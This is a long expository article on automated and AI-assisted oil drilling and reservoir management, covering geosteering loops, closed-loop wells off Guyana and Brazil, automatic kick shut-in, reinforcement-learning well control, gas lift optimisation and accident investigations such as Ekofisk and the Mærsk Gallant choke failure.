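Software now steers some oil wells and runs the rig without a person approving each command. In March 2026 the oilfield service company Halliburton (2026) announced that it and its partners had used software to do both at once on a well off Guyana for ExxonMobil. As with chemical plants, most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell or use the technology. They publish a lot about speed and accuracy, but much less about what the driller, the person at the rig's controls, still had to do.

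### From the drill bit to the surface and back

Many modern wells start vertically, curve, and then run sideways through a layer of oil-bearing rock that may be only a few metres thick. Two control loops keep such a well on course.

The fast loop runs inside the rotary steerable system, a tool just behind the bit that pushes or points it to one side while the pipe turns. Engineers program the planned curve into the tool before it goes into the well. Sensors 6 or 7 feet from the bit measure the hole's angle and compass direction hundreds of times a second, and the tool adjusts its steering every second, according to *What's Under the Hood* (2021) by SLB (formerly Schlumberger), one of Halliburton's main competitors.

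The tool can follow a plan, but the plan may be wrong about where the oil is. The slow loop corrects for this using other sensors that measure the surrounding rock, for example its electrical resistance, which is high where the pores hold oil and low where they hold salty water. Halliburton's instrument in Guyana can map boundaries up to 225 feet (69 metres) from the well. Readings often travel to the surface as pressure pulses in the mud, which can take up to 10 minutes. People or software then work out where the bit is among the layers, choose a new path and send a command down, which can take another 10 minutes. SLB's *Unlocking potential* reports that a crew off Brazil drilled a record 1,100 metres in 24 hours. At that pace, the bit advances about 15 metres before a 20-minute loop can correct its path.

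To interpret the readings, researchers often use a particle filter. It keeps hundreds of guesses about the layers and the bit's position, and reweights them whenever a measurement $y$ arrives:

$$w_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_i\,p(y\mid x_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(y\mid x_j)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of guess $x_i$, and $p(y\mid x_i)$ is the probability of the measurement if that guess were right. If two guesses have equal weights and the new reading is three times as likely under one of them, the weights become 75 and 25 per cent. In *High-Precision Geosteering via Reinforcement Learning and Particle Filters*, Muhammad and Srivastava (2024) passed the particle filter's estimates to a reinforcement-learning agent that made the steering decisions. The combination did better than either alone. A similar program needed only about 4 seconds per decision in a synthetic test, according to JPT's *Geosteering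 robot powered by multiple probabilistic interpretation and artificial intelligence*.

Computing speed does not limit this loop, though. An engineer who spent two minutes checking each new path would lengthen a 20-minute loop to 22 minutes. Baker Hughes' *Making automated reservoir navigation a reality* describes a product with such a check, in which the team approves or rejects each recommended change and the system sends the approved ones down the well. Speed is therefore a weak argument for removing people from decisions about the well's path, but a good one for automating the fast loop, where no person could keep up.

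At the surface, rig software controls the mud pumps, the motor that turns the pipe, and the hoist, which sets how hard the bit presses on the rock. All three affect the pressure in the well. Lowering pipe quickly pushes mud ahead of it and raises the pressure, while pulling pipe out quickly lowers the pressure and can draw fluid from the rock into the well (a kick). The software therefore needs a model of the mud's flow to calculate how fast each machine can safely run.

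A driller who distrusts the steering can stop drilling to keep the bit from going further off course. That makes steering easier to correct than pressure, although pipe that stays still for too long can get stuck. Sending the tool a new command is slower, because it stays on its old course until the command arrives.

### Which parts learn from data

Companies call almost any combination of these parts "autonomous". John de Wardt, a consultant who helped write an industry taxonomy of such systems, said in JPT's *What you need to know about automation vs autonomy* that many systems described as autonomous were not.

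The Guyana system seems to have relied largely on physical models. According to JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana*, the Norwegian automation company Sekal supplied DrillTronics, which uses a physics-based model to guide the rig's actions. Halliburton's LOGIX software steered the well with optimisation algorithms and geological inversion, which calculates what arrangement of rock layers would produce the measured signals.

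SLB drilled in the Peregrino field off Brazil for the Norwegian oil company Equinor. SLB (2024) describes the software that controlled drilling at the bottom of the hole as AI-driven, but does not explain what the software learned or from which data. Separate programs sequenced the pipe-handling machinery and adjusted the well's path.

The fast loop in the steering tool is closer to fixed automation. It turns the planned curve into a series of setpoints for angle and direction and uses feedback to hold them. JPT's *Level 3 Automation Achieved in Rotary-Steerable-System Downhole Control*, a summary of a paper by SLB engineers, places it at Level 3 on a scale of downhole automation. At Level 5, the top of the scale, the tool would drill the well with minimal supervision from the surface.

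A rig called "automated" can have even less autonomy, with a person still running the machines. ExxonMobil had two automated rigs among more than 30 in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico in August 2026. *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian* (Dang, 2026) describes one where a contractor operates the robotic pipe-handling machinery from a screen. This keeps people off the rig floor, where about a third of significant drilling injuries happen, according to an ExxonMobil executive.

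If a physical model sets a bad pressure limit, engineers can look for a wrong input, such as the mud density, but a learned model may have no single wrong number to find.

### The Guyana well

ExxonMobil, Halliburton, Sekal and the rig contractor Noble combined the steering software, the hydraulic model and the rig's controls into one closed-loop system. The system automatically steered about 470 metres of the well within the reservoir. The crew finished the reservoir section about 15 per cent ahead of plan and spent about 33 per cent less time running pipe into or out of the hole (tripping).

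The trade magazine Offshore adds that the reservoir section required no driller intervention on the controls. Halliburton's announcement does not include this claim, and it credits "ongoing feedback loops" between the drilling, geology and automation teams with keeping the closed loop reliable. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer can correct the system by changing a limit or target in the software without touching the driller's controls. A count of interventions should include those changes.

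At Peregrino's record pace, 470 metres would take about ten hours, so the automated steering was tested for much less time than the agent at Yokkaichi. A plan is also a weak baseline, because a team trying a new system may allow extra time for trouble. The tripping result is more relevant to safety. Some of the time saved may have come from shorter pauses and some from faster pipe movement, which pushes the well pressure closer to its limits. Halliburton does not report how close the pressure came to either limit of the drilling window.

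Halliburton and Sekal automated drilling on a well for Equinor in the North Sea, which Halliburton (2025) called a world first. Halliburton then bought Sekal in April 2026. JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio* reports that crews have used Sekal's software on more than 1,300 wells, but the figure does not separate wells where the software ran in closed loop from those where it only advised the crew.

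### What the 99 per cent at Peregrino counts

SLB and Equinor drilled 99 per cent of the length of a 2,695.5-metre section at Peregrino in what SLB calls autonomous control mode. The remaining 1 per cent is about 27 metres, roughly the length of one stand, the piece of pipe that a crew adds at a time. SLB does not say who drilled those metres or why the system was not in control. People probably drilled them, but a planned switch to manual control would be very different from a driller taking over because the system was making a mistake.

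Counting metres also leaves out everything that happens while the bit is not advancing. SLB's software performed 70 per cent of the connections, the operations that add pipe. If the rig used 27-metre stands and that percentage applies to the same section, the crew handled about 30 of roughly 98 connections without full automation. Crews stop the pumps for a connection, and the pressure in the invented well fell below the pore pressure when the pumps stopped. A section can therefore be 99 per cent autonomous by distance while people do much of the work when pressure changes most.

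SLB reports that drilling was 60 per cent faster over the five-well programme. The crews had also practised on simulators from 2020, which may account for some of the increase in speed.

A high percentage of automation can be a goal in itself. According to a JPT summary of work at the drilling contractor Helmerich & Payne, engineers on early projects counted nearly 100 per cent automation as a technical success "even at the cost of drilling performance". They now expect the software to match the best drillers. But a crew that wants a demonstration to succeed has a reason to leave the system on, much as operators at Yokkaichi phoned before stopping their system.

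### Limits and returns to manual control

Papers for conferences of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) and the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) give more detail about the limits. SLB used an AI steering system in a 12-well campaign in 2024, and the first two wells reached 85 per cent autonomy. SLB then challenged people to outperform the system. JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction* reports that the closed-loop system drilled 25 per cent faster than advisory mode and 48 per cent faster than the average in manual mode.

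From these two figures, advisory mode was about 18 per cent faster than manual control ($1.48/1.25\approx1.18$). The software's advice therefore sped up drilling even when people kept the final say, but removing them sped it up more, by 25 per cent. That second gain is much larger than the two-minute approval delay estimated above would explain. One possible reason is that people in advisory mode have to make many small adjustments by hand. Differences in the rock could also explain part of the gap, because the three modes did not necessarily drill the same layers.

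The system still required some interventions, though far fewer than human-driven drilling. SLB's engineers name two difficulties. The software has to recognise what the rig is doing, since a reading that is normal during a connection may be a warning during drilling. It also has to cope when data from the tool or commands to it fail to get through. A controller that keeps sending corrections before the first one has taken effect will steer the well past its target, so SLB's engineers designed theirs to respond "without overreacting". JPT does not give the number of failed transmissions or the reasons why 15 per cent of the drilling was outside autonomous control.

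The steering tool's automatic curve control originally worked only once the hole was at least 10 degrees from vertical, because the tool's measurements are less accurate in a nearly vertical hole. SLB's engineers added a mode for the start of the curve and tested it on 21 runs, where it reduced commands from the surface by a third on average. Eight of the runs used another supplier's measuring tools and sent only limited information to the surface. On those runs, the directional driller, who is responsible for steering, could still send corrections but had less information for judging when one was needed.

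JPT's *Fully Automated Directional Drilling Used on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* reports that software computed and sent every steering command on a well in the Norwegian North Sea while engineers supervised from shore, and that no override was required. JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor* quotes a paper by SLB and the Kuwait Oil Company that describes the human role as monitoring the system, validating its decisions and "intervening when necessary".

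| Task | What automation does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a planned curve | The tool corrects its steering every second | The directional driller sends changes when needed |
| Choosing a new path | Software recommends a path or sends it to the tool | Engineers approve it or supervise, sometimes from shore |
| Drilling and pumping | Rig software works within calculated limits | The driller watches and can take over |
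| Adding and running pipe | Software sequences the machines | The crew handles the remaining operations |
| Noticing a kick | Algorithms raise an alarm | The driller judges whether it is real |
| Closing the BOP | A controller has done it in tests | The driller normally does it |

### Detecting a kick and closing the well

Neither Halliburton's report on Guyana nor SLB's reports on Peregrino mention a kick or software that could close the BOP. Automatic kick detection has developed separately, largely because of the 2010 Macondo disaster, in which 11 people died. According to JPT (2015), an investigating commission found that the crew lacked the training and the technology to recognise the signs of a kick. Shell and Noble later installed an early-detection system on the drillship Noble Don Taylor. *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies*, a report for the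 US offshore regulator, BSEE, cites Norwegian data implying that early detection and automated response could prevent or mitigate the immediate causes of 54 per cent of kicks.

BP now uses kick-detection algorithms globally, and they are about 90 per cent accurate, Ann Davies, who heads its wells division, said in JPT's *BP Optimizes ‘On the Go’ Using Automated Drilling Through MPD*. Training them for MPD took longer because more variables change at once. Davies did not define accuracy. If a well has one kick in 1,000 hours of drilling, an algorithm that judged each hour correctly 90 per cent of the time would raise about 100 false alarms for that one kick. BP presumably means something better, perhaps that the algorithms catch nine kicks in ten. Brian Tarr, an engineer at Shell, told an SPE symposium that when the company was developing its system, industry requirements called for a measurement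 without specifying its accuracy.

Engineers have built controllers that close the well automatically when they detect a kick. Drillers can dismiss a false alarm, but such a controller would stop the work each time and might leave the pipe stuck. *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control* (Atchison and Dunphy, 2024) describes one from Safe Influx, a company that Atchison represents. When it detects a kick, it stops drilling and moves the pipe to a preset height so that no thick joint is in the way of the BOP. It then stops the rotation and the pumps and closes a BOP valve the crew selected in advance.

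Safe Influx and the equipment maker NOV tested the controller on simulators and then on a full-size test rig in Texas, where a second pump imitated the extra flow of a kick. The controller closed the annular preventer, a rubber ring that squeezes around the pipe and can open again, so the test did not involve cutting the pipe. SPE's *Automated Well Control Value Proposition* (2024) also lists field trials, including one with MPD. These tests are good evidence that the sequence works on real machinery. Public accounts of a controller closing a commercial well on a real kick, without the driller, are hard to find.

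The driller can interrupt the sequence with an emergency stop or switch the controller off, which protects against a false alarm. But if the driller halts the sequence after the pumps stop and before the BOP closes, a well that needs the pumps or the choke to keep its pressure up, like the hypothetical one, keeps taking in fluid. The driller then has to close the BOP by hand or restore the pressure quickly.

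The controller is also not a fully independent layer of protection. It reads data from the existing rig controls and sends its commands back through them, so a bad flow sensor could give both the driller and the controller wrong data. Its processor has a safety rating, but Atchison and Dunphy write that the complete system does not yet have one because certified rig equipment was not available. They call the controller a "driller's assistant", which seems fair.

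Weatherford, another service company, connects automatic shut-in to managed pressure drilling (MPD). According to Weatherford's *Automated Well Control*, its engineers and the client agree before drilling how large a kick the MPD system may handle and at what pressure or flow it must alert the shut-in controller. Deciding this in advance saves time during an emergency. The limits can still be wrong, since the pressures in the rock are uncertain before drilling.

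Halliburton and the Italian oil company Eni have connected managed pressure drilling (MPD) to rig automation on a deepwater exploration well off Indonesia. They reported more than 15 per cent better drilling efficiency and no loss of pressure control, according to World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (2026). Connecting the two systems makes sense because the choke has to be adjusted as the pump rate changes. But one wrong pressure estimate could then affect both systems, and the driller might have to take over both at once.

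### Why a misplaced well is easier to repair than fractured rock

If steering software takes a well out of the oil-bearing layer, the crew can usually drill a sidetrack. They plug the lower part of the hole with cement and drill a new branch from above the mistake. This can take days or weeks and cost millions of dollars offshore, but most of the reservoir is unharmed and the upper part of the well remains usable. In more serious steering errors, the bit can hit a neighbouring well, or enter a layer with a different pore pressure and start a kick.

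Fractured rock is harder to put right because a crack changes the limits within which the crew has to work. Unbroken rock resists cracking partly through its tensile strength, $T$, the pull it can withstand before it tears. An existing crack has no such strength, so in a simple model it reopens at a lower pressure:

$$p_{\text{reopen}}\approx p_{\text{fracture}}-T$$

The invented well had a drilling window from 446 to 470 bar. If the rock had a tensile strength of 15 bar, one mistake that cracked it would remove that strength and lower the upper limit to about 455 bar. Crews can plug a crack with fibres, flakes or cement, or line the hole with steel pipe, and these repairs sometimes restore much of the lost margin. The repairs may not reach a crack that has spread far from the well or through the seal above the reservoir. A sidetrack, which is a new hole drilled from the side of the old one,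 avoids the damage only if it branches off above the weakened rock and passes far enough from it.

If the repairs failed, no single mud density would keep the hypothetical well inside this narrower window both when the pumps were on and when they were off. The crew would then depend on the automatic choke at every connection.

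## Simulation and field studies of AI in reservoir management

A finished well may produce oil or take in water for decades, and somebody has to decide how fast. Like a plant operator, that person sets pressures and flow rates, but a reservoir can take months or years to respond and nobody can look inside it. Oil companies already let software adjust the equipment that lifts oil to the surface, in one case at more than 1,300 wells. Researchers have also trained AI to manage whole reservoirs, but the evidence for that comes only from simulators.

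### Choose, observe, update, choose again

Most reservoirs lose pressure as they produce. In a waterflood, a company injects water through some wells to keep the pressure up and push oil towards others. The result depends on the rock's permeability, which is how easily fluid flows through it. Engineers can measure permeability at the wells but have to estimate it everywhere in between. If a channel of permeable sand connects an injection well to a production well, the water runs along it and bypasses the oil.

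In the 2000s Jan Dirk Jansen and other researchers developed closed-loop reservoir management to cope with this uncertainty. Benndorf and Jansen (2017) explain in *Recent developments in closed-loop approaches for real-time mining and petroleum extraction* that its two main parts are data assimilation and optimisation. Engineers start with an ensemble, a set of perhaps 100 reservoir models that all fit what they know about the rock. They choose the well settings that do best on average across the ensemble and run the wells for some months. Then they adjust the models to match how the wells behaved, a step known as history matching, and use the updated models to choose new settings.

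"Best" normally means the highest net present value, the sum of all future income and costs with later amounts counting for less. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Nasir and Durlofsky (2022) use in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface systems*, it is

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\frac{\left(p_o\,q^{i}_{o,j}-c_w\,q^{i}_{w,j}-c_{inj}\,q^{i}_{inj,j}\right)\Delta t_j}{(1+b)^{t_j/365}}$$

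Here $N$ is the number of models. The three $q$ terms are the daily volumes of oil produced, water produced and water injected in model $i$ during time step $j$, which lasts $\Delta t_j$ days. The oil price is $p_o$, the two $c$ terms are the costs of handling water, and $b$ is the annual discount rate. In this study, the optimiser also had to keep the pressure at the bottom of each production well between 280 and 345 bar, and at the bottom of each injection well between 370 and 500 bar. No production well could deliver more than 1,526 cubic metres of liquid a day.

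The optimiser therefore counts water mainly as an expense. Nasir and Durlofsky set the price of oil at $55 a barrel and the costs of injecting and disposing of water at $5 a barrel each. At those prices, if a company injects one barrel of water for each barrel of liquid it produces, a well breaks even when five-sixths of its output is water.

The same loop can guide larger decisions. *An ensemble-based decision workflow for reservoir management* updates the models once a year and uses them to choose which wells to drill next, again on a synthetic reservoir.

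### A policy learned in advance

The classic loop is slow because every round of matching and optimising needs many simulations. Nasir and Durlofsky estimate about 560,000 for one small reservoir. They instead train a reinforcement-learning agent before production begins, treating each model in the ensemble as if it were the real reservoir. The agent receives only data an operator could measure (flow rates, well pressures and the share of water in the output), with realistic errors added. It learns a policy that sets new well pressures directly from the history of those measurements.

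Nasir and Durlofsky generated 1,000 two-dimensional reservoirs with sand channels in different places, each with five production wells and four injection wells. The agent made seven decisions, 200 days apart. It trained on 952 of the reservoirs, using 135,000 simulations. On 45 reservoirs kept out of training, it earned 14.7 per cent more than a single schedule that an optimiser had fixed in advance. That baseline is weak, because a fixed schedule doesn't use any data collected from the wells once they are running. They compared the agent with the classic loop on only three reservoirs, where it earned 3.8 per cent more on average.

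A second experiment used 2,500 three-dimensional reservoirs from five geological styles. The policy beat the fixed schedule by 32.7 per cent and came within 1.9 per cent of an optimiser that was given the exact rock properties. That optimiser did not always find the best solution, since the policy beat it on 47 per cent of the test reservoirs in the first experiment.

The test reservoirs came from the same geological styles as the training ones, so these results show that the policy can handle new reservoirs within those styles. Nasir and Durlofsky also used the test reservoirs to pick the best version of the policy, which probably inflates its score a little.

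Replacing the loop with a learned policy makes the system harder to supervise. In the classic version, an engineer who doubts a recommended rate can open the updated models and see what rock they assume. The learned policy assimilates data implicitly, inside a neural network with about 618,000 parameters, and outputs only the pressures. A company could run an ensemble of models alongside it for comparison, but that would use up some of the computer time the policy saves.

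Nasir and Durlofsky's follow-up, *Multi-Asset Closed-Loop Reservoir Management Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained one policy for four simulated fields with between 9 and 16 wells each. It did about as well as four separate policies and needed 31 per cent of the simulations. The study also added a limit on how far a well's pressure may move in one step:

$$\left|\frac{u_k-u_{k-1}}{u_{k-1}}\right|\le \varepsilon_c\,\varepsilon_{max}$$

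where $u_k$ is the pressure at step $k$ and $\varepsilon_{max}$ is the relative change that would take the well from the bottom of its range to the top. At $\varepsilon_c=0$ the pressure never changes, and at $\varepsilon_c=1$ it can cross the whole range at once. The policy receives $\varepsilon_c$ as an input, so engineers can tighten the limit without retraining. Tighter limits generally reduced the net present value, which is the price of having more time to notice a bad decision. At $\varepsilon_c=0.5$, a production well needs two steps, or 400 days, to cross its range. The limit slows the policy down but does not stop it from getting to a bad setting.

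### When the reservoir changes

A harder test is a reservoir that stops behaving like the training models. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (Fotias and Gaganis, 2026) simulated a site that stores carbon dioxide underground. The agent set the rates of three wells injecting the gas and eight wells removing salty water to relieve the pressure. It made 20 decisions, each covering two years. An agent given the full history of well measurements scored 19.6, the same as one given the pressure and gas distribution throughout the rock. An agent given only the latest measurements scored 18.3.

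Fotias and Gaganis then changed the simulated site so that an injection well failed, a leak opened, or barriers divided the rock into compartments. They compared two ways of retraining the agent. The first was to continue ordinary reinforcement learning in the altered simulator. The second was to take a small neural network trained to predict the original reservoir, adapt it to the altered one, and have the agent do most of its practice in the network.

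| Change to the site | Ordinary retraining | Best result with a learned reservoir model |
|---|---|---|
| Injection well fails | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Leak opens | −5.6 | 10.6 |
| Rock is divided into compartments | 12.5 | 14.4 |

The leak scores include an extra penalty, so they can't be compared with the other rows. The second method clearly did better, but its leak scores ranged from 10.6 to −16.0 depending on the kind of network Fotias and Gaganis used. They did not repeat the runs with different random starting points, so the ranking of the networks could be partly luck.

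Both methods also had advantages that a real site would not offer. Each used 800 steps in the altered simulator, equal to 1,600 years of operation, and the researchers had programmed the exact change into it. A company with a leaking site would first have to detect the leak and work out where it was. Fotias and Gaganis leave changes of unknown type or location to future work.

The reward they used under normal conditions has a more basic weakness, because it counts gas that escapes through the seal above the reservoir the same as gas safely stored. It is based on the gas injected minus the gas that comes back up through the production wells, which leaves out gas lost through the seal. The penalty for leakage applies only in the leak scenario. Oil studies can leave out even more. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*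 (2026) maximises total oil production and leaves costs and uncertainty about the rock for later work.

### Gas lift and pumps in real fields

AI has gone furthest in real fields with gas lift, a smaller task. When the reservoir pressure is too low to push oil to the surface, a company can inject gas into the well to lighten the column of liquid. Too little gas leaves the column heavy, while too much increases friction and wastes gas. The best rate changes with compressor pressure, neighbouring wells and the weather, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Automated gas-lift optimization reduces manual interventions by 85%*.

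The software finds the best gas rate by changing the rate remotely and measuring how much the well produces at each setting. It then moves to the best setting and repeats the test later. JPT's *Gas Lift Optimization in the Permian Uses Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence* describes how ExxonMobil used such a closed-loop system on more than 1,300 wells in the Permian Basin and reported 2.2 per cent more production. Small gains per well add up to a large one across the field. The gain is hard to measure because output from these wells declines anyway, so it depends on an estimate of what they would have produced without the software.

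Smaller trials report bigger effects. *A Robust Data Driven Method Using Multiphase Flow Meter Measurements* (2024) describes eight wells that ran autonomously. Production rose by an average of 18 per cent at three wells and held steady at the other five, which would be about 7 per cent overall if all eight had produced equally at the start. Ogden-Swift and Oram, who work for the supplier ORTOmation, report in *Closed-loop optimization improves Permian gas lift* that their optimiser used 44 per cent less lift gas on five wells while raising gas production. Vital Energy uses machine learning to adjust the electric pumps at the bottom of its wells, without human approval of the settings, according to JPT's *Unsung Hero Artificial Lift Boosts Production Without Breaking the Bank*. In the Amazon, JPT reports, SLB's software runs such pumps and doses the wells with chemicals.

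These companies give few details about how an operator can refuse a setting. The clearest account is in a supplier's paper, *Gas lift optimization achieved scale through automated model building automatic model tuning*. The operator sets the parameters within which the software works and decides how often it runs, typically every four hours. At that rate, 1,300 wells would generate 7,800 decisions a day, far too many for people to approve one at a time. Operators therefore have to set limits in advance to rule out settings they don't want, or switch a well back to manual afterwards. Oil & Gas Journal reports a reduction of up to 85 per cent in manual interventions, a figure that mostly measures saved labour.

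Automation has also removed an informal check. One industry specialist told JPT that optimisation used to involve a lot of "convincing someone to go out in the field and take an action". That was slow, but someone who knew the well could object.

Losing that check is probably acceptable for gas lift alone. A bad gas rate loses some production, and the next test can correct it within hours or days. But lifting more liquid also lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well, which draws fluids from the surrounding rock faster. An optimiser that measures production over a few hours could keep choosing settings that slowly draw in water. The risk is probably lower in the tight shale of the Permian than in a conventional reservoir with water directly beneath the oil.

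### How a harmful rate can look good

In such a reservoir, gravity holds the water down because water is denser than oil. A producing well creates low pressure above the water and pulls it upwards into a cone. In a simple model, the water rises to the well once the pressure difference exceeds

$$\Delta p=(\rho_w-\rho_o)\,g\,h$$

where $h$ is the height of the well above the water. With the densities in Nasir and Durlofsky's second study (1,025 and 849 kilograms per cubic metre) and a height of 20 metres, this is only about 0.35 bar. Until the cone arrives, the well simply produces more oil, so the faster rate looks better on every daily report. Slowing the well after that does not recover all the oil, because some stays trapped in the pores that the water invaded. Gas lying above the oil can be drawn down in the same way.

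Discounting makes the problem worse. Suppose a faster rate earns an extra $10 million a year for three years, but the water it draws in costs $5 million a year from year 6 to year 20. The company gains $30 million and loses $75 million. But at a 10 per cent discount rate, the gain is worth $24.9 million today and the loss $23.6 million, so even an optimiser with a perfect forecast would choose the faster rate. An agent trained over the 1,600 days of Nasir and Durlofsky's first study would not account for the loss at all, because the simulation ends in year 5.

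Discounting is reasonable for ordinary income, since a company can invest what it earns early, but it works badly for damage that money cannot repair or that falls on other people. A billion dollars of damage in year 30 counts as $57 million today. A firm limit on pressure avoids this because the optimiser cannot trade it against income, but engineers have to know where to set it. They could not have learned this from the simulator in Nasir and Durlofsky's first study, because its equations describe oil and water flowing through rock whose permeability never changes, so no seal can crack even at 500 bar.

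Nor can a fault slip. A fault stays locked while friction resists the force along it, and injected fluid weakens that friction by pushing the two sides apart. Ignoring any natural cement in the fault, it slips when

$$\tau>\mu\,(\sigma_n-p)$$

where $\tau$ is the stress along the fault, $\sigma_n$ is the stress pressing it shut, $p$ is the fluid pressure and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Take an invented fault with $\tau=140$ bar, $\sigma_n=600$ bar, $\mu=0.6$ and a fluid pressure of 350 bar. It is stable, but another 17 bar would make it slip.

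That pressure takes time to reach the fault, and it keeps arriving after injection stops. At a distance $r$, the effect of a short burst of injection peaks after roughly $r^2/4D$, where $D$ measures how quickly pressure spreads through the rock. If the fault is 2 kilometres away and $D$ is 0.1 square metres per second, the last day's injection would have its greatest effect on the fault about four months after somebody stopped the injection.

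### Three years of injection into the wrong rock at Ekofisk

On 7 May 2001, an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 to 4.4 shook the platforms of the Ekofisk oil field in the North Sea. Ottemöller, Nielsen and colleagues (2005), in *The 7 May 2001 induced seismic event in the Ekofisk oil field*, traced it to a single injection well, which a collapse in the reservoir had damaged. From 1999, about 15,000 barrels of water a day escaped from the well into the rock above the reservoir, and up to 12 million barrels may have escaped before the earthquake. No AI was involved, and the paper's explanation does not involve automatic control.

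ConocoPhillips injected water because it raised oil production and slowed the sinking of the seabed, which had dropped by more than 8 metres. The injection pressure was meant for a reservoir about 3,000 metres down, but the water came out at around 2,000 metres, where the pressure was enough to fracture the rock and lift everything above it. The seabed rose by about 25 centimetres in the northern part of the field, where engineers would have expected it to sink slightly.

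ConocoPhillips checked daily for leaks by measuring the pressure in the space around each well's inner pipe. In the leaking well, a cement plug blocked that space, and the leak was probably below it. The company had judged the plug to be low risk because it expected a leak to show up in the injection rate and pressure. These did change slightly in 1999, but people recognised the significance of the change only later. The well took only about 2 per cent of the field's injected water, so the loss would have been hard to spot in the field's totals.

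A learned policy also receives injection rates and well pressures. It could perhaps learn to recognise such a small change, but only if its training included leaks. At Ekofisk, the clearest evidence came instead from a survey two months after the earthquake, which revealed the bulge in the seabed, and from drilling in 2002, which met unexpectedly high pressure in the rock above the reservoir. ConocoPhillips then found the leak and permanently closed the well, which it could have done at any time in the previous three years if it had known there was a reason to.

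The platforms were undamaged, but several wells near the leak later developed blockages at shallower depths than usual.

A wider range of reservoir models would not necessarily prevent such accidents, because all the models can share the same mistake. In 2008 Statoil (now Equinor) began injecting oily water beneath the Tordis field, also in the North Sea, into what it thought was a large sandstone formation. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Faulty geology* (2009) reports that the formation was not there. The water probably filled some smaller sand layers, and then the rising pressure fractured the shale above them. Tordis had state-of-the-art control equipment, according to Oil IT Journal's *Geology rears its ugly head in subsea engineering mishap*, but better control would not have corrected Statoil's mistake about the geology. Somebody reported an oil slick on 14 May, and on 30 May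 a survey found a crater in the seabed, 30 to 40 metres across. Statoil stopped the injection within a day or so. By then about 1,100 barrels of oil had escaped through fractures that reached the sea floor.

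## Accident investigations: automatic systems that acted wrongly

At the Tordis field, good control equipment did harm because Statoil was wrong about the rock. A wrong measurement can also make good equipment do harm within minutes. Controllers act on measurements, which are only indirect indicators of what people care about. They use a gauge beside the choke to estimate the pressure at the bottom of the well, and a level sensor to estimate the distance between the water and the top of a dam.

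In three of the five main accidents described here, the automatic system kept acting on a proxy that no longer matched the real quantity. In the other two, loose fuses and a wrongly installed valve triggered the dangerous action. All five systems were conventional and used no machine learning.

### A choke that opened on a false reading

The crew of the drilling rig Mærsk Gallant were using managed pressure drilling (MPD) to test the rock's pore pressure, a test that involves lowering the pressure in the well until fluid starts to flow in. The automatic choke controller measured the back-pressure with a sensor just upstream of the choke. When the sensor began to read too high, the controller opened the choke to bring the reading down. The real pressure fell, and about 12 cubic metres of fluid flowed into the well, according to *Automatisering og autonome systemer* (Johnsen, Holen and colleagues,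 2020), a review for Norway's petroleum regulator.

A little algebra shows why nothing looked wrong from the controller's side. If the true back-pressure is $p$ and the sensor reads $b$ too high, the integral term of a PID loop keeps moving the valve until the reading $p+b$ equals the setpoint $r$. The true pressure therefore settles at

$$p = r - b$$

In the invented well from earlier, with the pumps off and a setpoint of 10 bar, a sensor that reads 8 bar too high makes the controller settle at a true back-pressure of 2 bar. The pressure at the bottom is then 443 bar, 3 bar below the pore pressure, while the screen shows a back-pressure of 10 bar, matching the setpoint.

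Other instruments on the Mærsk Gallant showed the situation correctly. The driller saw the pressure near the bit and the pump pressure fall together, noticed abnormal torque on the pipe, and closed one of the BOP's valves, but it leaked. The drill floor crew then decided to keep certain other valves shut, but the message did not reach the person operating them, who opened one by hand. The driller finally regained control by closing the BOP's annular preventer.

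The investigators attributed the incident to the crew's actions as well as the faulty sensor. The crew had not rigged the sensor's cable robustly enough, and had lowered the pressure a second time before circulating out the fluid that entered the first time. The well was therefore already close to trouble when the choke opened. Ottermo and colleagues still use the case as their example of an error in an automated system causing a well incident, which seems right, since the choke moved the pressure in the dangerous direction without a human command.

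A similar failure ended sooner on another exploration well. TapRooT's *Well Control Event in Exploration Drilling using MPD* reproduces a safety alert from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP). The crew were pulling pipe out of the hole when the only back-pressure sensor failed. The wrong reading made the controller open the choke completely, and 800 litres, a fifteenth of the volume on the Mærsk Gallant, flowed in before the driller closed the annular preventer. Neither account gives the time in minutes, but according to the alert, the crew responded quickly because they were watching the well closely.

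A choke that opens all the way is typical of a pressure reading that no longer responds to the valve. If the reading is off by a constant amount, the controller can still bring it to the setpoint, although the real pressure will be wrong. If the reading is frozen away from the setpoint, the controller cannot remove the error, so its integral term keeps growing. Suppose the reading sticks 4 bar above the setpoint, and the loop moves the choke by 0.1 per cent of its travel per second for each bar of error. The choke then opens by 0.4 per cent every second and goes from half open to fully open in about two minutes. Each new movement is more wrong as the real pressure falls, but the displayed error stays at 4 bar.

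### Merrimack Valley: regulators connected to an abandoned pipe

The same mechanism caused a much worse accident in Massachusetts. On 13 September 2018, a contractor's crew was replacing old cast-iron gas mains in Lawrence with plastic ones for the utility Columbia Gas. Regulators reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) in the supply line to about 0.5 psi for homes, opening when the downstream pressure fell and closing when it rose. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation report in 2019.

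At one station, the regulators sensed the downstream pressure through small tubes attached to a cast-iron main. The crew cut that main off from the system as planned, but nobody had first moved the tubes to the new plastic main. As gas drained out of the abandoned pipe, the pressure in it dropped and the regulators opened. The extra gas flowed through the new mains into people's homes. None of it reached the abandoned pipe, so the sensed pressure stayed low and the regulators opened fully.

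The station had a backup regulator in case the working one failed open, but the backup took its reading from the same abandoned pipe, so it opened too.

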